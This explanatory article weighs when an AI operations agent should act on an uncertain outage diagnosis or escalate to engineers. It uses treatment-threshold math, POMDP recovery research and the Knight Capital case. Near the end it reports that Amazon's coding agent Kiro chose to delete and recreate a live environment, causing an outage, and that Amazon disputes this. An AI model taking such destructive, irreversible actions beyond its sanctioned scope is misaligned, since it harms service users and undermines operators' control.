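# When an AI Operations Agent Should Act on an Uncertain Diagnosis and When It Should Escalate to Humans

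## The choice an operations agent faces during an outage

An operations agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that investigates failures in running computer services and may have permission to change those services. It works beside the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to be alerted and respond when something breaks. Both deal with incidents, which are unplanned losses or degradations of a service that require a response. At the start of an incident, nobody knows for certain what went wrong, and the service stays broken while they find out. Whoever is in charge has to choose repeatedly between attempting a repair based on a guess and investigating further while the outage continues. An agent can now make that choice in seconds.

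### A checkout that fails

At 14:00, engineers at a hypothetical online shop release a new version of the payment program, which the checkout page calls whenever a customer buys something. At 14:06, an alert goes off because the share of checkouts that fail has risen from under 1% to 30%. The alert starts the shop's operations agent.

The agent checks the telemetry, which is the data the system records about itself. It includes measurements such as memory in use and failures per minute, logs of events, and traces that follow one customer's request through all the programs that handle it. Payment calls now take eight seconds instead of half a second, and the checkout logs hold thousands of timeouts. The agent hypothesizes that the 14:00 release broke something and picks a matching remediation, an action meant to end the incident. The obvious choice is a rollback, which returns the software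 to its earlier version. The agent rolls back at 14:15 and then verifies the result by watching whether failures fall and the backlog of half-finished orders clears, both of which happen by 14:25.

In this example, the guess was right. The failure mechanism comes from an illustration in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026). The new version stores data in memory and never discards any. Memory fills, and the program stalls while it tries to clear space. Payment calls slow down, the checkout page times out and retries them, and the repeated calls slow everything further. The timeouts are a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the impact. The root cause is the fault in the release, because removing it would end the incident and prevent the same failure. An incident may have several root causes. Zhao and colleagues define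 a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain "on which an operator could have acted", which excludes earlier causes such as the decision to hire the programmer.

If the agent had restarted the payment servers instead, their memory would have emptied and customers could have paid again, but only for about six minutes. Such a restart is a mitigation, an action that reduces harm to users whether or not anyone knows the root cause. Mitigation is often the right first step, but during those six minutes the graphs would look the same as if the root cause had been fixed. Zhao and colleagues therefore count a recovery as complete only when the service meets its target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

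*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides the same course of events into eight stages: detect, triage (sort and rank the alerts), diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. At the approval stage, a written policy determines whether a human must confirm the repair. Whoever writes that policy has to specify how good a diagnosis must be before the repair goes ahead.

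### Why the cause stays uncertain while the outage runs

At 14:10 the agent knows none of this. A bad release could explain why payments slowed just after it, but so could trouble at the company that processes the shop's card payments, a changed network rule, or a sale that brought in more customers than the database could serve. The timing favours the release, but in a shop that releases software several times a day, any slowdown will come soon after a release. Language models seem prone to mistaking this kind of timing for evidence of a cause. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates them as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still poor at telling causation from correlation.

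Eshun and colleagues observe that in data and software pipelines the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of its cause. In the shop, the most noticeable errors come from the checkout page, which nobody changed. Retries and queues add to the problem because they can make a component affected by the fault look less healthy than the one that caused it.

The telemetry is also always partial. Systems commonly keep only a sample of their traces and average their measurements over time. Clocks on different machines disagree, and some programs log very little. Zhao and colleagues point out that a component that records a lot about itself can look more suspicious than its neighbours simply because it supplies more evidence. A more capable model doesn't solve the problem of missing data because, as they write, "Reasoning cannot recover information that was never observed." If nobody set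 up a memory graph for the payment program, a memory leak and a slow card processor may look the same to the agent. It must then either take another measurement or report that it cannot tell them apart.

Faults can also coincide. For example, the release might leak memory while the card processor is also having problems. If a rollback then reduced failures from 30% to 12%, the agent would have to work out whether it had identified the wrong cause, the right cause but made an incomplete repair, or only one of two causes. The rollback would also have changed the system the agent is trying to diagnose.

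Some of this uncertainty never clears up. In the survey behind Cisco's *The $600 Billion Wake-up Call* (2026), only 38% of technology executives reported that they consistently identify the root cause of an outage. In many organisations, an agent that waited for certainty would be waiting for a diagnosis that staff often don't reach even after the outage, when they are under less pressure.

### Act, gather evidence, hold or escalate

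The agent has four options at any moment. It can act, which in the shop might mean rolling back, restarting, adding servers or switching to a second card processor.

The agent can gather more evidence. Reading more telemetry takes time but doesn't change the system. A test changes it slightly. For example, the agent might send a trial order through the checkout, or put the old version of the payment program on one of twenty servers and compare that server with the rest.

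The agent can put the system into a safe holding state, a limited condition in which it can stay with little further harm until more is known. The shop could let customers browse and fill their baskets, and store their orders without taking payment. It would lose some sales but charge nobody twice. Not every system has such a state, and someone usually has to build it before an outage.

The agent can also escalate by handing the decision to a human, along with the evidence it has gathered so far. The evidence matters as much as the handoff, because an engineer who receives only an alarm has to start the diagnosis from scratch.

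Zhao and colleagues describe the agent's choice more formally. At each step, the agent chooses whether to make a query, run a test, act, escalate or stop. The choice depends on its current beliefs about the candidate causes, the observations so far, the map of which services rely on which, its stored knowledge, its tools and its permissions. Any action must be one the agent may take without a new human decision, and further evidence cannot expand that set of actions, so an agent that is 99% sure of a repair still has to ask if it lacks permission to make it.

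An agent can keep working after it escalates, and combining the options is often better than choosing only one. At 14:10 the agent can page the engineer and, while waiting for a response, put the old version on that one server. If that server recovers while the other nineteen keep failing, the agent has strong evidence that the release is at fault and has already done a twentieth of the repair. If the card processor is at fault, all twenty servers will stay slow. The agent will have lost very little, and the engineer will start with evidence against the most tempting hypothesis.

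### What waiting costs, and what a wrong repair costs

The most obvious harm from waiting is lost money. Cisco puts the average cost of downtime at $15,000 a minute, based on a survey of 2,000 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. At that rate, the nine minutes between alert and rollback in the checkout example would cost $135,000. According to PagerDuty's *Announcing the 2026 State of AI-First Operations Report* (2026), more than two-thirds of organisations lose over $300,000 an hour, or $5,000 a minute, in major incidents. Both companies sell tools for shortening outages, and both figures come from surveys, so they are best read as orders of magnitude, and a small shop loses far less.

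The harm done per minute also changes as an outage continues. Retries pile up, queues lengthen, and customers who would have waited five minutes have gone elsewhere after twenty. If a fault is corrupting data, every minute adds orders that somebody must correct by hand.

Escalating takes up human attention, which an agent can overlook. In Cisco's survey, 89% of technology leaders named the need for large numbers of staff as one of the burdens of an outage. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports that more than a third of organisations have a high-impact outage at least once a week. An agent that escalates every doubt hands back the work it was bought to do, and people who receive too many pages stop reading them carefully.

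The other risk is a false remediation, an executed action that fails to help or makes the incident worse. At a minimum it wastes time, because the outage continues while the action runs. It can also do further damage. Suppose the 14:00 release changed the format in which the database stores orders, and the old version cannot read the new format. A rollback at 14:15 would then garble the orders from those 15 minutes, and the shop would still have the original outage to fix.

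A wrong action can also destroy evidence and make later diagnosis harder. Restarting the payment servers clears the memory that would have shown the leak. The system then differs in two ways from the one that worked at noon, and somebody has to separate the effects. Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs would give AI read-only access during incidents, largely for this reason, in answers that Salter (2026) published as *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). Long argues that any power to change things that is great enough to be useful is likely to be dangerous too, and that incidents are confusing enough without having to unwind "a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed."

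That is a good argument against careless write access, but a more useful action is not necessarily more dangerous. The danger also depends on the action's reversibility, which is how surely, quickly and easily someone can undo it, and its blast radius, which is how much of the system it can affect if it goes wrong. Restoring the old version on one server out of twenty is easy to undo and affects little of the system. A full rollback across a changed database is hard to undo and affects much more, even though the diagnosis is the same. How sure the agent needs to be therefore depends on the repair as well as on the evidence. Each repair has its own action threshold, which is how probable the diagnosis must be for acting on it to have a better expected result than not acting.

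### How an agent works, and what it may do

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that runs a loop. The model receives the alert and a list of tools, each with a fixed input format. One tool might return the payment program's memory use between any two times. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another request or draws a conclusion. Older diagnostic software ran the same analysis on every incident, whereas an agent chooses each query based on the last result.

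A rollback is one more tool on the agent's list, so owners can control the agent's powers quite precisely by leaving such tools off or requiring a check before they run. Zhao and colleagues recommend a broker between the agent and the system that tests every call against policy. They would also give the model no access to passwords or general command lines.

Permissions usually come in four levels. At the first, the agent has read-only access and can query telemetry and report what it finds. At the second, it can also recommend the rollback, but a person carries it out. At the third, it prepares the rollback and runs it once a person has approved. At the fourth, it acts alone, though usually within limits. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, even this level covers only reversible actions that people approved in advance, with automatic checks afterwards and a switch to turn the agent off.

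There is little research on the upper levels of autonomy. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and graded each by the behaviour its developers had tested. Fourteen only analysed evidence supplied to them or gave advice on it. Six chose their own queries but changed nothing, and none were graded as acting after approval. Two acted alone within narrow bounds, but nobody had tested whether either improved recovery in a controlled comparison on a live service.

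Managers are more relaxed than that record suggests. Of the 300 IT leaders surveyed for Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), 85% were comfortable with AI that investigates read-only and 84% with AI that recommends a fix. Comfort fell to 56% for AI that changes code or configuration, and only slightly further, to 52%, for fully autonomous remediation. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% of organisations required human involvement when AI repairs systems that customers use.

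Using agents for diagnosis is common by late 2026. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the monitoring company Splunk of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries, 62% of whom frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a product that the vendor NeuBird introduced in December, in which an agent acts as incident commander, directing the response and calling people in when it needs their judgment. Most users in Splunk's survey say agents help them spot problems sooner, but 14% say recovery has become slower since agents arrived. More than half have no way to measure whether their agents' diagnoses are right, so they lack the accuracy rate that any rule about when to act would need.

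## How sure to be before acting: the treatment threshold from medicine

Doctors often treat patients before they know what is wrong, and how sure they want to be depends on the disease and the treatment. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it isn't very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be nearly certain before starting it. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer expressed this reasoning as a formula in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The formula applies just as well to an agent that is 70% sure a software release broke the checkout.

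### Deriving the threshold

In the model, the diagnosis is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, and the doctor either treats or doesn't. Each of the four combinations gets a utility, a number for how good that outcome is. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its two outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the doctor should make the choice with the higher expected utility. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the algebra in a review of how doctors decide whether to treat tuberculosis.

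Only two differences between the four utilities matter. Let B be what the patient gains from treatment if the diagnosis is right, and C what the patient loses from treatment if it is wrong. Compared with not treating, treatment changes the expected utility by

pB − (1 − p)C

The doctor should treat when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

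The fraction on the right is the therapeutic threshold, which for an operations agent is the action threshold. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 50%. If a mistake does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 91%, and if it does a tenth as much, the threshold is 9%. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so any unit works if it can measure both. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows medical, monetary, psychological and opportunity costs, as long as they are combined into one number.

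A doctor who doesn't treat a patient often leaves them alone, whereas an agent that doesn't act usually escalates. B and C therefore have to measure how much better or worse an action turns out than handing the problem to an engineer would have. Medical researchers have also applied the model to referrals. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* widens the treatment threshold into a "decision threshold" that also covers referring a patient to a higher level of care. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the model to explain which patients primary care doctors refer.

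*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives an engineering version of the rule, for when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should decline to answer and leave the case for special handling. Under Chow's rule, the machine gives its most probable answer only if that answer's probability is at least 1 − t, where t is the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error, and a right answer loses nothing. Compared with making the right repair, escalating loses B and making a wrong repair loses B + C, so t is B/(B + C) and 1 − t is again C/(B + C). The rule handles any number of candidate answers because it uses only the most probable one, but that works only if all errors cause the same loss, which is rarely true in an outage.

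### One diagnosis, two repairs

We can return to the online shop with the failing checkout, using rounder numbers. An engineer who gets a page needs 30 minutes to log in, find the fault and fix it. The agent needs 5 minutes to run a repair and check whether it worked. A correct repair saves 25 minutes compared with escalating, so B is 25.

Suppose the agent suspects the 14:00 release and wants to roll it back. The release did not change the database, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the agent can restore the new version immediately. The shop then loses only 5 minutes, because the engineer starts that much later. C is therefore 5, and the threshold is 5/30, or 17%.

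Suppose instead that the agent suspects retries have jammed the order queue with duplicates, and wants to empty it. If it is right, the deleted orders are worthless. If it is wrong, it deletes real orders, and the shop stays closed for another four hours while staff rebuild them from the card processor's records. C is 5 + 240 = 245 minutes, and the threshold is 245/270, or 91%.

If the agent is 70% sure in both cases, the rollback saves an average of 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 5 = 16 minutes. Emptying the queue has an expected saving of 17.5 minutes and an expected loss of 73.5, so it loses 56 minutes on average. The agent should therefore roll back the release and leave the queue alone. A single confidence threshold for all repairs can't lead to both decisions, because the agent is equally sure in each case. For example, a rule to act only above 80% would wrongly block the rollback at 70% and wrongly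 let the agent empty the queue at 85%.

Strictly, p should be the probability that the repair will help, which can differ from the probability of any one diagnosis. Suppose a memory leak (40% likely) and a bad setting (30%) both came with the release. A rollback fixes either one, so p is 70% even though neither diagnosis is more than 50% likely. But if a diagnosis is 70% likely and its repair works 70% of the time, p is only 49%. Some repairs also do damage even when the diagnosis is right. For example, a rollback might corrupt every order stored in a new format, whatever caused the outage. That harm reduces B as well as increasing C.

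Engineers can also lower the threshold by reducing the harm from mistakes, even without improving the diagnosis. *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* describes a research programme that made recovery fast, then let machine-learning detectors trigger it. The detectors raised a fair number of false alarms, but they could still improve availability if an unnecessary recovery caused little enough disruption.

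### When a check is worth its delay

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of testing first, which replaces the single treatment threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result. If the probability is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because the disease would be likely enough to treat even after a negative result. The doctor should test only when the probability is between the two thresholds, where the result can change the decision.

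The position of both thresholds depends on the accuracy of the test. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity (Sp) is the share of people without it who test negative. In terms of B and C, the formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give become

testing threshold = (1 − Sp)C / [(1 − Sp)C + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × C / [Sp × C + (1 − Se)B]

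Each is the original formula with B and C weighted by how often the test gives the result in question.

Suppose the agent can spend three minutes comparing a sample of the queued orders with the card processor's records. The check confirms the diagnosis 90% of the time when the orders are duplicates and reveals the mistake 80% of the time when they are real. The agent empties the queue if the check confirms the diagnosis and escalates if it doesn't. In 100 incidents, 70 involve duplicates, and the check confirms 63 of them, saving 25 minutes each time, or 1,575 in all. In the other 30, it wrongly confirms the diagnosis 6 times, losing 245 minutes each time, or 1,470 in all. The net saving is 105 minutes, or about 1 minute per incident. Since the check itself takes 3 minutes, the agent would do better to escalate at once.

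If the specificity is 0.95, wrong confirmations fall from 6 to 1.5 per 100 incidents, and the gain rises to about 12 minutes, or 9 after subtracting the three-minute delay. Improving sensitivity instead would help much less, because even a check that never missed a true duplicate would gain only 2.8 minutes at a specificity of 0.8, which is less than the delay. Before an irreversible action, the most important property of a check is how reliably it catches a wrong diagnosis.

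Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why the weaker check does so little. When the check confirms the diagnosis, the probability rises from 70% to 63/69, or 91.3%, which is just past the threshold of 90.7%, so the agent gains almost nothing by acting. De Rooij and colleagues warn that a test with drawbacks of its own may not be worth making even between the two thresholds, typically when the probability only just exceeds the lower one. Here the lower threshold, the one for testing, is 68.5%, just below the starting probability of 70%.

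The natural check before a rollback is to run the old version on one server for three minutes. Assuming this check has the better specificity of 0.95, the probability that the release is at fault drops only to about 20% if the server fails to recover, which is still above the 17% threshold. The agent would roll back whatever the result, so the check would only delay the repair.

| With a 70% diagnosis, the agent... | Rollback (a mistake costs 5 minutes) | Emptying the queue (a mistake costs 245 minutes) |
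|---|---|---|
| acts at once | saves 16 minutes | loses 56 minutes |
| acts only if a check with specificity 0.8 confirms | saves 12 minutes | loses 2 minutes |
| acts only if a check with specificity 0.95 confirms | saves 13 minutes | saves 9 minutes |

The table gives averages compared with escalating at once, after deducting the three minutes for the check.

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected result with a piece of evidence minus the expected result without it. No check can be worth more than a perfect one. For the rollback, a perfect check would prevent a 5-minute loss in 30% of incidents, which is worth 1.5 minutes, so no check that takes longer than 90 seconds is worthwhile. For the queue, a perfect check is worth 17.5 minutes. The one-server trial becomes worthwhile once a mistaken full rollback loses more than about 17 minutes, as many real ones do.

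### Paging the engineer at the same time

If the agent pages the engineer as it starts the rollback, the engineer can log in while the rollback runs. A mistaken rollback then barely delays the human repair, and C falls from 5 minutes to almost nothing. If the engineer loses one minute working out what the agent did, the threshold is 1/26, or about 4%, so the rollback is worth trying even when the diagnosis is unlikely to be right.

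For the queue, a parallel page changes little. C falls from 245 to 240 and the threshold stays at 91%, because nearly all the harm from that mistake comes from the lost orders. The page does make checking more worthwhile, since the check no longer delays anyone when the agent ends up not acting. On balance, the better check now saves 10 minutes instead of 9, while the weaker one still loses about half a minute.

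Parallel paging interrupts the engineer more often. An agent that is right 70% of the time, and pages only after its rollback has failed, disturbs the engineer in 30 incidents out of 100. With parallel paging, it disturbs the engineer in all 100 and saves 5 minutes in each of those 30, an average of 1.5 minutes per incident. At the $5,000 a minute from PagerDuty's survey, that saving is worth $7,500 per incident, which is enough to justify waking the engineer. For a minor slowdown at a small company, the saving probably isn't enough.

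### Choosing a sequence of repairs

Most incidents involve several decisions, and each affects the next. In papers published between 2005 and 2011, Joshi, Hiltunen, Sanders and Schlichting worked out a sequential version of the problem for distributed systems, which are programs spread over many machines. The work was a collaboration between AT&T and the Performability Engineering Research Group at the University of Illinois.

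They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies the states the system may be in (here, which faults are present), the available actions, and the possible observations, such as alarms. It also specifies the probability that each action moves the system from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the penalty for each action. "Partially observable" means that the controller never sees the true state, only observations that may mislead it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The controller keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step. A policy assigns an action to every possible belief, and the best policy restores the system with the lowest expected total penalty.

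Shani and Meek's *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* gives realistic times for repair actions in a data centre. Restarting a service takes 5 seconds, rebooting a machine about 10 minutes, and re-imaging it (wiping it and reinstalling its software) about 2 hours. The last resort is to call a technician, who may take two weeks. Escalation is thus one more action on the list, which always works but is very slow.

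Suppose a machine has either a passing fault (70% likely), which a reboot cures seven times in ten, or a damaged installation (30%), which only re-imaging cures. A 10-minute reboot is worth trying before a 120-minute re-imaging if its chance of success is above 10/120, or about 8%. The first reboot has a 49% chance. If it fails, it has also served as a test, because by Bayes' rule the failure lowers the probability of a passing fault from 70% to 41%. A second reboot then has a 29% chance of success. After two failures the chance is 12%, and after three it is 4%, so the controller should re-image. The hand-made policy that Shani and Meek use as their baseline works in much the same way, retrying an action three times before moving on to a stronger one.

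A POMDP can also weigh tests against repairs. *Stochastic-Model-Driven Adaptation and Recovery in Distributed Systems* (Joshi, 2007) describes a framework that chooses between gathering information and advancing the recovery so as to minimise the cost of the whole sequence of actions. The slides for *The Lost Art of Abstraction* (Schlichting, 2006) contrast this with a greedy controller, which considers only the effects of the next action. A greedy controller will tend to undervalue tests, because a test repairs nothing and its benefit comes a step later.

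Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. With ten actions and ten possible observations, the next step can go 100 ways and the next three can go a million ways. Joshi, Sanders and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic Recovery Using Bounded Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, made the problem manageable by proving lower bounds on the cost of recovery. A controller that uses these bounds provably terminates, so it cannot keep testing and restarting forever. It clearly outperformed a heuristic controller in simulations of a realistic e-commerce system whose diagnostic information could be imprecise.

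In simulations, Shani and Meek used planning to cut the average cost of a recovery by more than a third, with no new repairs and no experiments on running machines. They ran the hand-made policy on simulated machines, learned a POMDP from its logs, and used the POMDP to compute a new policy. Each stronger repair cost four times as much as the one below it. With four kinds of fault and four kinds of alarm, the new policy lowered the average cost from 222 to 142, compared with 137 for a policy computed from logs labelled with the true faults. With eight of each, it lowered the cost from about 29,000 to 18,300, compared with 15,700 with labelled logs.

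These machines are simulated, though, and the model assumes that they fail independently and that repairs can remove faults but never create them. Neither assumption would hold in the shop, where a slow payment program also slows the checkout. *Failure Recovery*, by Guo, McDirmid and colleagues, describes recovery procedures that spread a small failure from machine to machine until a whole cloud service went down. A policy computed assuming that repairs are harmless will use them too freely.

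Researchers still build on the method. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) uses a POMDP to control recovery in services that run as several identical copies. Operators of these services mostly rely on fixed rules or a regular schedule for recovery. Its method splits the computation among agents working in parallel, so it can handle systems too large for the standard calculation.

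### Where the model can mislead

The most obvious difficulty is choosing values for B and C. After half a century, medicine still has no agreed method for doing this. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, health professionals in Rwanda set their own threshold for treating tuberculosis at 52.5%, and those in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh set theirs at 25%. Thresholds calculated from the harms and benefits were between 2% and 12%. One explanation for the gap is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to a death from untreated disease. In the Rwandan study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

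An engineering team may well feel the same about an agent that turns a small outage into a large one. This can be rational, because a bad repair reduces the owners' trust in the agent as well as causing downtime. The team can include that loss of trust in C if it does so openly.

A team often doesn't need to know exactly how much time a mistake would waste, because it can run the formula backwards. At 70% confidence, acting is worthwhile as long as a mistake wastes less than 25 × 0.7/0.3, or 58 minutes. Judging whether a botched repair would take more or less than an hour to clean up is much easier than estimating the exact time. However, the estimate must include rare disasters. If the supposedly reversible rollback turns out to be irreversible one time in twenty, and then wastes 245 minutes, the average time lost to a mistake rises from 5 minutes to 17, and the threshold rises from 17%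 to 40%. The one-server trial with the better specificity then saves just enough time to make up for the three minutes it takes. A team that cannot estimate the harm from disasters can limit how often the agent may make a false remediation and train a policy to stay within that limit, as researchers did in 2026.

A second source of error is that the true cause may be missing from the list, because the probabilities of the listed causes add up to 100% either way. *Recovery command generation towards automatic recovery in ICT systems by Seq2Seq learning* (2020) argues that POMDP methods need a probability model of the system in advance, which is hard to build for a system as complex as OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. Engineers also have to define the possible actions beforehand. Shani and Meek concede that in practice even the number of possible faults is unknown at first. They suggest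 running the old policy inside the learned model and comparing its predicted cost with the average in the real logs. A gap of more than 20%, for example, would suggest that the model is defective, though it wouldn't identify the missing fault.

Language models partly solve this problem because they can propose causes that no engineer wrote down. They can still miss the true cause, and the simplest protection is to reserve some probability for "none of these". If the agent reserves 20%, its 70% diagnosis drops to 56%, and the most harm worth risking from a wrong action drops from 58 minutes to 32. The diagnosis is still well above the threshold for the rollback.

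The worked example also treats every minute of outage as equally bad. People tend to assume that if damage accelerates, the agent should act on weaker evidence, but that depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the damage done per minute grows in proportion to how long the outage has lasted, so that a 30-minute outage does 36 times the harm of a 5-minute one. The rollback threshold then rises, from 17% to 27%, because the five minutes that a mistake adds come at the end, when minutes are dearest. (A parallel page would remove them.)

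The threshold falls when waiting does more harm but the harm from a mistake stays about the same, as happens with very sick patients. De Rooij and colleagues report a study that presented clinicians with hypothetical patients who had HIV and possible tuberculosis, and inferred the threshold from their choices. It was 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. In the shop, suppose that rebuilding the lost orders costs a fixed sum, equal to 240 minutes of outage at the original rate, and that the loss per minute then rises tenfold. B becomes 250 and C becomes 290, so the threshold for emptying the queue falls from 91% to 54%. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* observes that the threshold shifts as a patient improves or deteriorates, and an agent likewise has to recalculate it as the outage develops.

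Finally, the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of p, so it is reliable only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers have measured how well calibrated language models are, and calibration matters far more for some repairs than for others. An agent that states 70% confidence but is right only half the time still saves an average of 10 minutes per rollback. If it states 95% confidence before emptying the queue but is right only 80% of the time, it loses an average of 29 minutes instead of saving the expected 11.5.

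High thresholds are also the hardest to check against experience. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's surest diagnoses are right more than 91% of the time, a team would need 31 correct ones in a row. With one error, it would need 50 diagnoses in total.

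## Repairs that made things worse: Knight Capital in 2012, AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The shop example used an assumed figure for the harm from a mistaken repair. On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and one repair its engineers attempted spread the fault from one server to eight. AI agents have since started to make damaging repairs too.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

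Knight Capital Americas accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Some of that trading went through a program called SMARS, which took each customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated what went wrong and set out its findings in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

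The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determined which function SMARS ran. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders endlessly if activated.

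On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag still triggered Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $10 million for each minute of the incident.

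Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The positions were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to stop the problem, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the removal, so the share of the loss it caused is unknown.

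### The diagnosis behind the removal

Uninstalling the new code makes sense only if the new code was causing the runaway orders and the old code was safe. That was a natural diagnosis, because the new scheme had started that morning and the trouble began with the first trades. The shop's agent reasoned the same way when it rolled back the 14:00 release. Such reasoning often works. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) analysed thirty incidents at a range of organisations and found that ten began with a new release or a configuration change. In one of the ten, the responders correctly assumed that the latest release was to blame and rolled it back without investigating further.

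The behavior of Knight's servers was evidence against the diagnosis. If the new code had been at fault, the seven servers that had it should have misbehaved and the eighth should have been healthy. Instead, the seven were healthy and the eighth misbehaved. Comparing the version on each server with the number of orders leaving it would probably have exposed the mistake within minutes. Knight was poorly equipped to do this because it had no adequate way of checking the orders leaving SMARS against those coming in. The 97 e-mails were also evidence of the real cause, since they named a function that should no longer have existed on any server, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem, even after the market opened.

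The team could also have uninstalled the new code from only one server. That server would have started sending runaway orders as soon as flagged orders reached it, refuting the diagnosis while six servers were still healthy. The result would have been even harder to misread if the engineers had first written down what they expected to happen.

The removal also failed to recreate the system that had worked in July. It brought back July's code, but customers' orders now carried a flag that Knight had repurposed for the new scheme, and Knight had never tested the old code with those orders. Before any rollback, an agent needs to check whether anything outside the software, such as the format of a database, has changed since the old version last ran.

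The engineers didn't need a diagnosis to disconnect SMARS from the market, because that would have stopped the orders whichever code was at fault. Knight would have lost business, since SMARS handled at least 1% of US share trading, but this would almost certainly have cost it far less than $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a malfunctioning system. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit their loss limits, but SMARS had no such control. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

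### Kiro and the AWS cost tool, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS, the company's cloud computing business, in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays the newspaper's findings, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which a program runs. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineer involved didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior AWS employee described two such outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

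Amazon rejects this account in a public reply and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with them. It also calls the report of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

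The two accounts are compatible on most points. The Financial Times also reported the excessive permissions, and Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The dispute is mainly about which of these to call the cause. The misconfigured role is a strong candidate under Zhao and colleagues' definition of a root cause, because someone could have corrected it before Kiro acted. But the role explains only why Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it chose to. An engineer with the same role might have made the same choice. Finding out whether agents make it more often would require comparing agents and engineers who have the same permissions and face the same faults. Since the incident, Amazon has required peer review for access to live systems, which should catch a bad choice by either an agent or an engineer.

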